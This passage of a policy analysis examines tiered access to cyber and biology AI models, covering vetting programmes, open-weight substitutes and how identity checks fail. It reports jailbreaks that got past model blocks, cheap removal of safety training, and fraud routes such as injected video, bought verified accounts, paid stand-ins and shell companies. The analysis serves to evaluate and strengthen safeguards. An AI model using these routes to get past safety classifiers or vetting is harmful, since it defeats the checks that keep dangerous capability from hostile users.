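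OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced the next specialised model in May, again as a limited preview. Blue and Red followed in August. OpenAI now has this arrangement:

| Models | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier supported general models | Standard blocks | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
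| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard blocks | Standard blocks, with an exception for organisations approved for Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard blocks | Standard blocks | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

The same Blue approval unlocks less on newer models. A defender with Blue gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but still faces the standard blocks on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI has been working to extend these lighter restrictions to GPT-6 Astra, so the coverage may change again. A safety case that relies on "approved customers" would have to specify which models and blocks the approval covers, and be updated whenever either changes.

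A Blue user can get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra if her organisation also has Red approval, but an independent researcher who passed the same identity check cannot.

Individuals can generally apply only for Blue. They must be adults with a paid plan, secure their accounts with a hardware key and pass an identity check, which OpenAI doesn't offer in every region. In August, OpenAI said both tiers were available to approved individuals and organisations, but it has since limited Red applications to organisations, with exceptions for some individuals. Enterprises can apply through an administrator, and governments have a separate route.

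OpenAI asks organisations about their security capabilities, their planned defensive work and anything else it needs to judge whether they are trustworthy. It publishes less detail than Anthropic about what would count as proof. It also considers the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem, which matters for the benefit of granting access but is little help in judging whether the applicant is hostile.

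In April OpenAI wanted to use "clear, objective criteria" and automate access decisions over time, so that it wouldn't be arbitrarily choosing who could defend themselves. That approach seems to suit a tier like Blue, but OpenAI still chooses who gets access at the top. Red organisations don't automatically get GPT-6 Cyber. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that it would go first to a small number of approved customers, because of concerns that it could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

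Automated verification has also failed at least once. OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue accounts after correcting a technical fault, and asked their owners to apply again. It doesn't say how many accounts were affected or what the fault was, but it evidently no longer trusted some of its approvals. A false-negative rate measured while the system was working properly would not have included these accounts.

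OpenAI doesn't allow customers to extend Daybreak to their own clients and instead directs security firms to a partner programme. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes the programme as bringing OpenAI's models into the products and services that defenders already use. *Request Daybreak Access* says that the company's checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that they work together with existing safeguards.

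### Access to biology models

OpenAI offers biologists two kinds of tier. One lets vetted organisations use its general models for life sciences work. The other gives them GPT-Rosalind, a separate family of models for research on genes, proteins and drugs.

The tier for general models is open only to organisations. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a research purpose consistent with the applicant's institutional mission. A vaccine company that wants to analyse viral proteins would easily meet this requirement, but a marketing agency with the same request would not. Feldman and colleagues propose a similar check that compares a user's output with declared work, whereas OpenAI makes its comparison using the application form. The institution must also name someone responsible for insider threats and report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

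OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels of access. Rosalind Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. Rosalind Research covers frontier biological work, and a limited set of its members can use the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. OpenAI reviews an organisation's application to decide which level it qualifies for, and moving from Discovery to Research requires a further review.

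Discovery users get a weaker model than Research users but are monitored more strictly. OpenAI seems to accept less monitoring of organisations it has examined more closely. This is reasonable if the closer review detects hostile applicants well, but a hostile applicant who passes it gets a stronger model and is monitored less.

Companies apply through an Enterprise or Business agreement. Academic labs at US universities have a separate plan, and the principal investigator or a designated lab lead applies for it. A lab isn't covered by another lab's approval just because its members have a university email address. All of these approvals cover internal work only.

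Rosalind Biodefense, launched in May according to Buntz (2026) in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*, gives accepted applicants free use of the model for projects such as outbreak modelling and early detection. Academic, non-profit and government-affiliated teams can apply, as can small and medium-sized companies. According to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, applicants explain who is involved, what they plan to do and how they will share the results, and the form has sections on biosecurity and access controls. One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, screens orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI accepts qualified applicants from anywhere in the world, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, whereas its academic plan is only for US universities. The requirement to share results may help with vetting, since a hostile group would have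 to invent a public project and keep it going.

In biology, Anthropic instead exempts some users from its classifiers, as it reported in February. Those users get the same model with fewer blocks.

Anyone can use a version of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins, through Google's servers. Only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) gives this as an example of commercial tiering. The restriction protects Google's business interests, but non-commercial status is weak evidence that a user is safe, since a state weapons laboratory is also non-commercial.

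### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. It covers specialised biological AI tools, which make predictions or designs from biological data, not general chatbots. Their central idea is that checks should depend on both how dangerous a tool is and how much of it the user receives.

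A developer can release the full model, including its code, training data and weights, or keep the model on its own servers and let users send requests through an API. With an API, the developer can watch for odd patterns of use, keep the safeguards in place and close accounts. Someone with the full model can remove the safeguards and share the model, and the developer can't take it back. The framework therefore lets developers apply checks one level looser for API access than for a full release.

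| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | General model trained on diverse protein or genome sequences, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of a gene therapy virus that escape existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
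| 4, high | Trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

Developers assign the level based on how far someone could misuse the tool, for instance to make a virus more harmful or to evade screening of DNA orders. Three features can raise a tool's level: new experimental data in its training, the ability to produce working designs unlike anything in nature, and usefulness across many organisms. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that nobody has established best practices for these ratings. If a developer mistakenly rates a level 3 tool as level 2, the tool becomes available through an API without any check.

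The checks build on one another:

- To establish that a user is identifiable and legitimate, the developer confirms an email address or phone number and looks for an affiliation with a relevant institution or group.
- To establish a reason for access, the developer also verifies identity more firmly, by a call or a government document, and checks that the person belongs to the scientific community. Publications or conference records can serve, and so can an employer with a relevant mission.
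- To establish a specific project, the developer also examines funding documents or evidence of institutional oversight, and contacts somebody else at the institution who knows the project.

Contacting a colleague is probably the hardest check to fake, because faking it requires a second person inside a real institution to lie or be deceived. The framework requires it only for access to the full model of a level 4 tool. Someone who wants the same tool through an API needs only a confirmed identity, scientific credentials and a reason. Companies that make DNA to order sometimes ask for more for high-risk orders, including signed approval from an institution's biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello ask for less because software produces designs, and a user would still have to make the physical agent.

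Six interviews with developers and funders informed the framework, and 15 more interviews and a workshop followed. The experts could judge whether the checks were practical, but they couldn't measure how many hostile applicants would pass. Interviewees worried that measures of legitimacy favour researchers at wealthy, established institutions, and one wanted a human reviewer to weigh unusual cases.

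OpenAI takes a broadly similar approach in its biology programmes, keeping GPT-Rosalind on its own or its partners' servers and asking institutions to explain their intended use. Security programmes have fewer natural equivalents of a grant or a biosafety officer. The closest match is Anthropic's requirement that Specialized Access applicants show that they are authorised to test a system and list the tasks they can't do with Red Team Access.

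### The part governments play

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, its highest tier, in collaboration with the US government. The tier covers attacks on systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that banks use to transfer money, and most organisations that only defend such systems don't need it. A government may know whether a company is a front for a foreign intelligence service, which no certificate would reveal, so its involvement could strengthen the vetting premise considerably. Anthropic's published rules don't name the agencies involved or explain what happens if they and the company disagree, so outsiders have little basis for judging how much the joint review adds.

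Anthropic is also working with US government partners to expand Project Glasswing, focusing on organisations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements.

OpenAI also offers access to governments. Its Government Trusted Access for Cyber supports approved government missions, governments' own systems, or protected infrastructure that a government has validated. Under the terms in the application form, contractors may use this access only for the approved government work, not to protect their own businesses. The terms also rule out offensive operations, so an intelligence agency that used the tier to break into a foreign network would breach its contract. In biology, OpenAI has opened GPT-Rosalind to selected US government and allied partners with public health or biodefense missions.

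Some public bodies test the models that these tiers unlock. In April OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute so they could evaluate its cyber capabilities and safeguards.

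## Whether users outside a tier are really denied the capability

The case that tiered access keeps misuse risk low rests on the premise that an unvetted person can't get the same help from an ordinary account or another company's model. A developer can test the first part by trying to get past its own blocks, but the second depends on what other developers release.

### One model behind two sets of blocks

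Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's public and restricted models, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has stronger blocks on cybersecurity and biology, and only these blocks separate its users from what approved customers get. Someone who found a reliable way past them would have much the same help as an approved penetration tester, without being vetted.

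In April 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to selected organisations and had no plans for a general release, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*. This was a stronger boundary than the one that followed, because outsiders had no account whose blocks they could attack. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced a version for everybody, which passed queries on some topics to a weaker model. Anthropic set these blocks cautiously and accepted some false alarms. The blocks triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

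A jailbreak soon got past the blocks. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the US government imposed export controls because of it, and that both models returned around the start of July. By then, Anthropic had added a classifier that stopped the technique in over 99% of cases. Vetted defenders had lost access to Mythos because of a weakness in the public version.

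That figure covers one technique that Anthropic already knew about, so it is weak evidence about new techniques. A persistent user could also do better than 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, about 63% of people who tried 100 times would get through at least once. Anthropic can ban accounts that keep trying, and identity checks would help stop banned users from opening new accounts.

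In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. This is reassuring to the extent that people looked hard for one, but less severe jailbreaks may still exist. Because the model was better at hacking, Anthropic also set a wider safety margin than it otherwise would have, and accepted that the classifiers would keep blocking some harmless work.

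OpenAI's top tier has an extra barrier, because ordinary accounts can't use GPT-5.6-Cyber. But much of the difference between that model and the public Sol model is that it refuses fewer requests, so a jailbreak that made Sol comply would recover much of the difference.

The blocks also have to hold back more capability than they did in the spring. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. Zero Energy has stronger defences than the institute's earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with Astra. It does show that a jailbreak of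 Astra would expose much more than the same jailbreak of Sol, so a developer has to keep improving its blocks just to hold the risk steady.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Better customer vetting would not have shortened this pause, because the people the classifiers have to stop never apply to a trusted-access programme.

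### Products that return only a patch or an alert

A developer can rely less on blocks by not giving users direct access to the model. Anthropic does this with Claude Security and with partner tools that run Mythos in the background, each of which returns one kind of result, such as a suggested patch or an alert.

Anthropic seems right that direct access is the riskiest case, since jailbreaks usually take repeated attempts in which the user adjusts to the model's answers. But customers without direct access still choose what the model reads, so they can steer it to some extent. Anthropic says it and its partners have measures to verify that the model keeps to its task.

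A security patch can help an attacker because it shows where the flaw was. Lee (2026) tested this in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, using Firefox, whose developers publish security fixes in the browser's source code before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

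A customer who gets a patch for software that other people also run learns of a flaw in those people's systems. Anthropic's rule that customers scan only code they own doesn't prevent this, because most companies' code contains open-source components that thousands of other companies use. An alert reveals less, although a hostile customer could learn which of his own actions triggered it.

The extra risk from Claude Security is probably small, because Anthropic no longer withholds much of what the product provides. Since Fable 5.1, users at every access level can search source code for vulnerabilities. The product still doesn't help users write exploits, but Lee's result suggests that an attacker with a patch and $1,000 can sometimes get that help elsewhere.

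### Substitutes and marginal risk

A model's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what a refused user could do anyway. It depends on that user's best alternative, such as a rival company's model, a downloadable model or an internet search.

A rival that runs its model on its own servers can tighten its checks later, but a developer that has published the weights cannot. Removing the safeguards from a model with published weights can also be cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama model for less than $200 of computing. Toh and Jain want regulators to keep the most capable models from public download, but that rule would bind only developers within those regulators' jurisdiction.

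Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones vary with the skill and the models compared:

- On cybersecurity, the AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.
- On the research group Epoch AI's index of cyber skills, GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October, which put it six to seven months behind, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.
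- On general ability, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind in early December, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

These figures suggest that a gate on any one model's cyber skills keeps them from determined outsiders for about half a year.

What happens when that time runs out is less clear. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's earlier argument that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, that little had changed more than a month after its release, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. A few weeks after he made that argument, there was a rush of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, which people called Black October. Lambert largely stands by his argument, though nervously, and concedes that "fine" understates the turbulence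 for anyone who wasn't expecting it. He still thinks a leak would have looked more like an acceleration of existing trouble than a sudden jump in risk, partly because finding an exploit is only one step in an attack.

Lambert's test of the argument is weaker than he suggests. GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index, so nobody had yet seen what happens when a full equivalent is free to download. The October disclosures are also hard to interpret, since they would increase if attackers had better tools or defenders were searching harder.

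### How the value of a gate decays

The example programme can show how a substitute affects the value of a gate. As before, the programme admits one of its 20 hostile applicants a year, and an attempt succeeds 3% of the time with the unblocked model and 1.2% with the blocked one. Now suppose a substitute becomes available to everyone, and each refused applicant switches to it if it is better than the blocked model.

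| Successful attacks a year | No useful substitute | Substitute gives a 2% chance | Substitute gives a 3% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevented by the gate, compared with unblocking for everyone | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Added by the tier, compared with blocking everyone | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Total from all 20 people | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.60 |

As the substitute available to users outside the tier improves, the risk that the tier adds and the harm that the gate prevents shrink in the same proportion. The gate still turns away as many honest applicants, so the premise that it prevents enough harm to justify this can fail well before the substitute matches the restricted capability.

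Total harm more than doubles across the table even though the tier's marginal risk falls to zero, which shows a weakness of marginal risk as a measure. If three developers release equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that its model adds nothing to what the other two provide, even though the three together caused the whole increase in harm. Anthropic's separate estimate of absolute risk partly addresses this weakness.

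If people can jailbreak the developer's own public model to get the same capability, the tier would appear to add no risk, just as it would if a substitute were available elsewhere. But the developer would be responsible for that alternative, so it couldn't reasonably subtract the harm from its risk estimate.

The decay also starts again with each new model. GPT-5.4 was released in March, and by October a gate on its skills would have withheld little, because GLM-5.3 had overtaken it on Epoch's index. A gate on GPT-6 Astra, which scored 171, still withheld a good deal. A safety case therefore needs a date by which the developer will again compare the gated model with the best substitute.

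### The head start for defenders

Supporters of gating reply that even a short delay is valuable. When Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview, it wanted to give defenders time to find and fix vulnerabilities before similar models became generally available or reached malicious users. The withholding premise then requires only that outsiders go without the capability long enough for defenders to do this.

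In April, Anthropic estimated that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate". It expected AI to advance substantially within months, while defending the world's infrastructure might take years. By those estimates, defenders' head start would be much shorter than the time they need. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came within three points of Mythos Preview that same April, and the best open-weight model was within five points by October.

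Even a short head start can do lasting good, because a flaw that defenders fix stays fixed after attackers get an equivalent model. If defenders fix enough flaws in six months to cut everyone's chance of success in the example from 3% to 2%, the 20 hostile people would average 0.40 successes a year instead of 0.60 once the substitute has caught up.

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in OpenBSD, was 27 years old. But finding a vulnerability protects users only after someone has fixed it and they have installed the fix, and volunteers maintain many of the most widely used programs. In August Anthropic offered $35 million in credits for work on open-source security, partly to automate finding and patching flaws.

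Lee's experiment shows how giving defenders a head start can backfire. Every published fix reveals where the flaw is, and attackers no longer need a frontier model to use that information. If defenders publish thousands of fixes faster than people install them, users who update late may be worse off than before. The head start should therefore be measured from the day an attacker could first exploit a flaw to the day the update reaches users.

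The head-start argument also supports removing a gate once an open-weight model matches the gated capability. Attackers then have the capability anyway, so keeping it from unvetted defenders mostly hurts them. Opening vulnerability discovery to all Fable users is consistent with this reasoning, although Anthropic still restricts the more dangerous steps.

The argument is weaker in biology. A software fix can reach every user within weeks, but protecting a population against a new virus takes longer. Marginal risk is also harder to estimate, because studies have mostly compared AI models with the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews this evidence. An OpenAI study of 100 people found at most a mild, statistically insignificant gain from GPT-4, and a trial with 153 participants found that models from mid-2025 did not significantly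 help novices complete laboratory tasks. On computer-based tasks, however, a 2026 study found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Developers now restrict access to stronger models than those in the laboratory trial, so its result is weak evidence that the restrictions withhold nothing.

Specialised biology tools are harder to withhold because many are already public. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading tools that found that 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. If OpenAI refuses someone access to GPT-Rosalind, they could download some of these tools instead, though they would still need the materials and laboratory skill to make anything from the tools' designs.

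## Checking identity and how fraud defeats it

The identity premise, that approved customers are who they claim to be, usually depends on a check that an applicant can finish on a phone in a few minutes. Banks and governments have used such checks longer than AI developers have, so most of the evidence about how the checks fail comes from outside AI.

### Identity proofing and its assurance levels

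The US government's current standard is *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July 2025. It defines identity proofing as "establishing a relationship between a subject accessing online services and a real-life person" with some degree of confidence. The definition covers only people, so a provider could follow the standard fully and still know nothing about the company an applicant claims to work for. The standard also does not establish whether the person is suitable for the service, which is a matter for vetting.

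Temoshok and colleagues divide identity checking into three steps. Resolution picks out one person among everyone the service covers. Validation confirms that the evidence is genuine and its details are accurate. Verification confirms that the evidence belongs to the applicant. A forged driving licence should fail at validation, while a stolen one should pass validation and fail at verification.

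They grade evidence as fair, strong or superior. A phone account can count as fair. Strong evidence needs a photo or other biometric and an issuer that follows written procedures under outside oversight. Superior evidence also carries digitally signed data, as the chip in a modern passport does. There are three identity assurance levels (IALs):

| | IAL1 | IAL2 | IAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Online or in person, with or without staff | Online or in person, with or without staff | In person, with a trained agent in the room or on video at a kiosk the provider controls |
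| Evidence | One piece of any grade | One superior piece, two strong pieces, or one strong and one fair | Same as IAL2 |
| Link to the applicant | For example, returning a code from a confirmed address; a face comparison is optional | A face comparison, a code posted to a confirmed address, or a login to an existing digital account | A face or other biometric comparison, and the provider keeps a biometric sample |
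| Attacks it should limit | Mass automated sign-ups, invented identities, use of stolen personal data | Also basic forgeries, stolen documents and simple trickery | Also advanced forgeries, advanced trickery and customers who later deny having enrolled |

Persona, an outside company, checks the photo IDs and selfies that individuals submit, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. A driving licence alone would satisfy NIST's evidence rule for Identity Assurance Level 1 (IAL1) but not for IAL2. A passport alone could satisfy the rule for IAL2, but only if the software verifies the digital signature on its chip. NIST wrote these levels for federal agencies and Anthropic doesn't claim to meet them, so falling short of IAL2 wouldn't be a breach. But "government ID and selfie" in a safety case doesn't necessarily mean IAL2.

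### A remote check, step by step

An online check with a document and a selfie usually has five steps. Temoshok and colleagues set maximum error rates for several of them.

1. The applicant photographs the document live. Software tries to confirm that a physical document is in front of the camera. Anthropic refuses photocopies, screenshots and photos of photos.
2. Software tests whether the document is authentic, by examining its layout and security features and comparing the barcode with the printed text. It may accept no more than 10% of fakes and reject no more than 10% of genuine documents.
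3. The applicant takes a selfie, and a liveness test looks for signs that the camera is seeing a mask, a printout or a screen. Fewer than 7% of such spoofs may get through.
4. Software compares the selfie with the portrait on the document. It may wrongly match two different people at most once in 10,000 comparisons.
5. The provider looks up the name, date of birth and document number in the issuer's records or in another reliable database. It also checks death records.

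The lookup is only as reliable as the records a checker can access, which matters for a developer like Anthropic that accepts documents from most countries.

Multiplying these limits together understates most attackers' chance of success, because few of them have to beat every step. The limits are 10% for a fake document, 7% for a spoofed face and one in 10,000 for a wrong face, which multiply to about one in 1.4 million. But someone with a false licence that carries his own photograph can take a real selfie, which will match. Only the authenticity test and the lookup can then stop him, and the lookup will find nothing wrong if the other details on the licence belong to a real person. In that case, his chance of success may be close to 10%.

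The FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026), a draft industry standard, distinguishes counterfeits, which someone other than the issuer made from scratch, from tampered documents, which are genuine but have been altered. A tampered document keeps many of its real security features, so a test that checks only for those features could miss the change.

### Independent tests of remote checks

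In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security ran the Remote Identity Validation Rally, which tested commercial systems for checking documents, matching faces and detecting spoofs. The department published the results without naming vendors, but several companies that did well have identified themselves.

Document checks did poorly in a test of seven systems on genuine American identity cards and fakes that a government forensic laboratory helped to supply. Five of the seven accepted more than the permitted 10% of fakes, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One system rejected over 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of the fakes.

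The systems differed widely. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that Microblink's system accepted 0.88% of fakes and rejected 3.15% of genuine documents, while Incode's accepted 13.79% of fakes and rejected 0.6% of genuine documents. If the example programme's 20 hostile applicants a year all used forged documents and faced no other checks, Microblink's system would admit about one every six years and Incode's would admit nearly three a year. A safety case that mentions "document verification" without naming the system and its error rate therefore gives readers little basis for judging how much protection the check provides.

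These figures come only from American documents, and it is unclear which states those documents cover. Microblink's *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification* describes more than 2,000 genuine documents from 23 states and Washington, DC, while Biometric Update mentions only Maryland and California. In an earlier round of tests, accuracy varied with the issuing state and the model of phone. It very likely varies between countries too.

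Face matching worked better. The testers had 1,632 volunteers use three models of smartphone, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Of 16 systems, ten met the department's minimum standards and five met its stricter goals. Paravision's system, the best at telling people apart, made 26 false matches in nearly eight million comparisons between different people.

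Impostors don't choose their victims at random, though. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that the median system made 11 times as many false matches when the two people were demographically similar. If a system only just met NIST's limit of one in 10,000, an 11-fold increase would raise its false match rate to about one in 900. That is still far better than most of the document tests, so the face match is probably not the weakest step.

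The 18 liveness systems varied widely. Identy.io's system let no attack through but rejected 6% of genuine users. The earlier round shows how badly the weakest systems can perform. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that testers made more than 1,200 spoof attempts on 21 systems. Four systems stopped every attempt, and the median error rate on screens and printouts was 2%, but one system missed 88% of them.

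These liveness tests used fakes that the testers presented to a camera. In an injection attack, somebody instead feeds forged video directly into the data stream. Temoshok and colleagues warn that every kind of remote proofing is vulnerable to this in some way, including a live video call with a trained agent. Face comparison doesn't prevent it, and liveness tests help but don't cover every case. Their standard tells providers to look for signs of virtual cameras and to analyse the video for forgery. During a live call, the agent must also make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object in front of their face. Criminals are already selling tools for such attacks. American Banker's *$300 AI tool kits let criminals bypass bank security* describes widely available software that targets financial institutions' liveness checks.

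A test with a fixed set of fakes also can't measure how fraudsters learn. Resistant AI's *Money Muling 2.0* argues that groups that mass-produce forged documents can test them against an institution's controls and adjust them until they pass. Resistant AI sells software that detects forged documents, so it has an interest in presenting the threat as serious, but the argument is plausible. A system that accepted 1% of the fakes in a laboratory test might accept most copies of a design that got through.

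### Checking a business

Many applicants to access tiers are organisations, and NIST's levels don't apply to them. A checker has to establish that the organisation exists, that it operates where it claims to, and that the person applying is authorised to act for it.

To establish that the company exists, the checker looks up its registration number in the official registry and compares the legal name, status and directors with the application. The address is harder to judge, because a registered address may be a mail-forwarding service that hundreds of companies share. To confirm the applicant's authority, the checker should contact the company through details found independently, since whoever filled in the application chose the phone number on it. The checker also needs to verify the applicant's identity, because someone else could apply in the name of a director who does have authority.

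The Consumer Federation of America's *Follow the Money* (2026) argues that a bank should also know who controls an account. That person may not appear in the registry, because one person can own a company while another is listed as running it.

FinTech Global's *Inside the verified account economy* (2025) describes how researchers at Resistant AI tested whether criminals can get around identity checks by buying a bank account that has already passed them. The researchers first watched the market and found roughly 3,000 offers on about 100 websites. In one month, 55 channels on the messaging service Telegram carried more than 150,000 offers, covering over 3,000 companies. The researchers then negotiated with one seller, paid half the price in advance and received the login, access to the linked email account and some of the documents used in the application.

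The account the researchers bought was live and usable, although its documents were fake and the company was not in the business registry. Evidently, whoever opened the account did not do a proper registry lookup, or the lookup failed. The purchase shows that at least some of these offers are real, which others in the industry had doubted. How many are real is unknown, because the researchers reported only one purchase and the counts are of advertisements, which may include repeats and scams. Resistant AI's *Top 7 quotes from our conversations with fraud enablers* adds that sellers of documents and accounts have delivered much more often than they have cheated, but gives no numbers.

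Resistant AI's *Top 5 threat intel insights of 2025* lists platforms including banks, crypto exchanges, marketplaces and social networks, and doesn't mention AI developers. Demand for trusted-access accounts is presumably smaller, and the tier's vetting would catch some buyers. But the sellers seem to specialise in getting through verification rather than in any one industry, so they could probably adapt to an AI developer that uses similar checks.

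### When every check passes truthfully

Better software would stop many of the frauds above, but it would not stop a person who takes money to pass the check for somebody else.

Suppose that a hostile applicant pays a student to apply for him and then uses the account himself. She photographs her own passport and takes her own selfie, and her details match the government's records, so the check correctly confirms her identity. The identity premise still fails, because the developer has verified the student but is serving the hostile applicant. If vetters examine the student's background, they will find nothing wrong with it.

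Temoshok and colleagues list seven kinds of attack on identity proofing, and none of them involves a willing stand-in. The closest is social engineering, in which an attacker tricks somebody into completing the check, for instance by posing as an employer. The recommended defences include training staff to notice distress or coercion, and sending a notice to the person's confirmed address. Both depend on the person objecting, which a paid stand-in won't do. Even IAL3 only makes the arrangement more awkward, because the stand-in has to turn up in person and leave a biometric sample, which the provider could later compare with the user's face.

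There is less evidence about hired stand-ins than about forgeries, probably because a successful case looks like an ordinary customer. Security Point Break (2026) reports an account by Group-IB, another company that sells anti-fraud tools, of how criminals open European bank accounts to move stolen money. The sign-up appears to come from somebody with a French SIM card, the identity session looks authentic, and the first login appears to come from a customer with a new phone. None of these events triggers an alert when an analyst reviews it alone. Resistant AI thinks some of the real identities on sale come from desperate people selling their own, though it considers large data leaks a main source.

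A shell company, which has a legal registration but no real business, can defeat business checks in the same way. The registration is genuine, the address accepts post, and the applicant has authority to act because she is the only director. FinTech Global reports that some sellers of verified accounts will also form a company, supply a registered address or build a website for it. Researchers have posed as customers to test how carefully company-formation agents check their clients.

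A shell company could pass the business check for Anthropic's Defense Access, but it would struggle to produce the evidence of past work that Red Team Access requires.

Identity checks rely on the government that issued the document, so if a state prints a genuine passport in an invented name, it will pass the authenticity test. Checking the passport against official records won't help if the same state keeps them.

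Banks still have these problems despite strict legal duties to keep criminals from opening accounts. ProPublica found that scam networks had used accounts at Bank of America, Chase, Citibank, HSBC and Wells Fargo. The banks say they invest heavily in detecting fraud. AI developers began verifying customers more recently, and mostly without a regulator that inspects how they do it.

### What a passed check does support

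A passed check is still useful evidence that there is a real person whom investigators could reach. Accountability is one of the reasons that Temoshok and colleagues give for identity proofing, with the example of somebody changing how much water a dam releases. How far an investigator gets depends on how the applicant passed:

| How the applicant passed | Which identity checks could have caught it | Where the record leads |
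|---|---|---|
| Honestly | None needed | The user |
| Forged or altered document | Authenticity test, database lookup | Nobody, or a stranger whose details the forger copied |
| Synthetic face or injected video | Liveness test, face match, analysis of the video | The victim of the identity theft |
| Hired stand-in | None | The stand-in, who may be able to name the person who paid |
| Shell company | Only a closer look at who owns the company and what it does | A director, who may be a stand-in too |

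Someone can get past an identity check by paying another person to verify in their place, but that person is then a witness whom investigators can question. This may deter some people from selling their identity, if they understand what the account could be used for and expect to be questioned.

Identity checks also make it more expensive for a banned user to open a new account. The materials for cheating a check are cheap. Resistant AI found that templates for fake documents cost about $28 on average, and reports that under $100 can buy access to thousands of real identities, some with selfies or videos. American Banker reports stolen Social Security numbers for as little as $20. An account that has already passed a check should cost more, because somebody has to do the work and risk failing, but none of these figures is the price of such an account.

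Time is a better guide to what the checks add. One seller told Resistant AI that he could make an account to order in one to three days. In the earlier example, a novice needed nine replacement accounts to get his 100 dangerous answers. Buying them one after another would delay him by nine to 27 days, compared with 126 days if each account took two weeks. If he ordered all nine at once, the delay could be three days or less. These are one seller's claims about other kinds of platform, so they are weak evidence of the real delay at an AI developer. But they suggest that a developer should estimate the delay by trying to buy accounts as well as by asking its own testers to open them.

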